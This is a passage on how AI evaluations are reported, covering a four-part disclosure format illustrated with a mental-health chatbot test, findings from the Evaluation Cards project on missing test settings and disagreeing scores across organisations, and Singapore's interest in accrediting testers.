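Even if the prompts stay secret, a company can disclose what it tested. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes reporting four things: the activity that the test represents, the setting, the work the AI must produce and the result that evaluators check. For the mental-health chatbot, a short report might read:

- **Activity:** responding to disclosures of self-harm
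- **Setting:** adults writing in English, with the crisis line connected
- **Required work:** a reply and, where necessary, a transfer to a counsellor
- **Result checked:** whether the transfer went through

A clinic that treats teenagers would see at once that the test doesn't cover its patients and that nobody checked the quality of the reply itself. Gautam and colleagues would add the models that acted as auditor and judge, the uncertainty from repeated runs, and a list of what the results do not establish, such as legal compliance.

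*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive attempt at a shared format. The researchers reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to decide what a report should contain. People rarely adopted earlier formats that they had to fill in by hand, so the researchers' software fills in the cards from public sources. Each card shows who reported a score, what information is missing, and whether other reports of the same score agree.

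By June 2026, the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. These figures measure how much the software has collected, and don't mean that developers have adopted the format. The cards mostly reveal how little people report:

- 96.5% of the results, counted once for each model and measure, lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model's replies had.
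- 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark have results from only one party.
- In 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 showed differences above the researchers' 5% threshold.

Developers supplied none of the basic settings for 180 combinations that both they and an outsider had reported, while outsiders supplied an average of 16.6%. Independent reports were more common for safety benchmarks than for tests of agents or general ability. The differences between organisations don't prove dishonesty, because different settings or chance could also cause them, but a reader can't determine the cause without the settings.

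The cards can't display internal evaluations that companies never publish. They have a field for linking to a plan registered before the test, which would address the problem of reporting only the best sample, but that field was empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues are working to integrate the cards with Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, and are in contact with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain.

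Participants in Singapore's pilot asked for common standards on what to test and how, and for a scheme to accredit testers. Accreditation could make it harder for a company to hire a testing firm that never finds anything wrong, if the accrediting body sees some of the results. In July 2026, Singapore AISI still listed shared reporting standards for AI systems among the things evaluators need.
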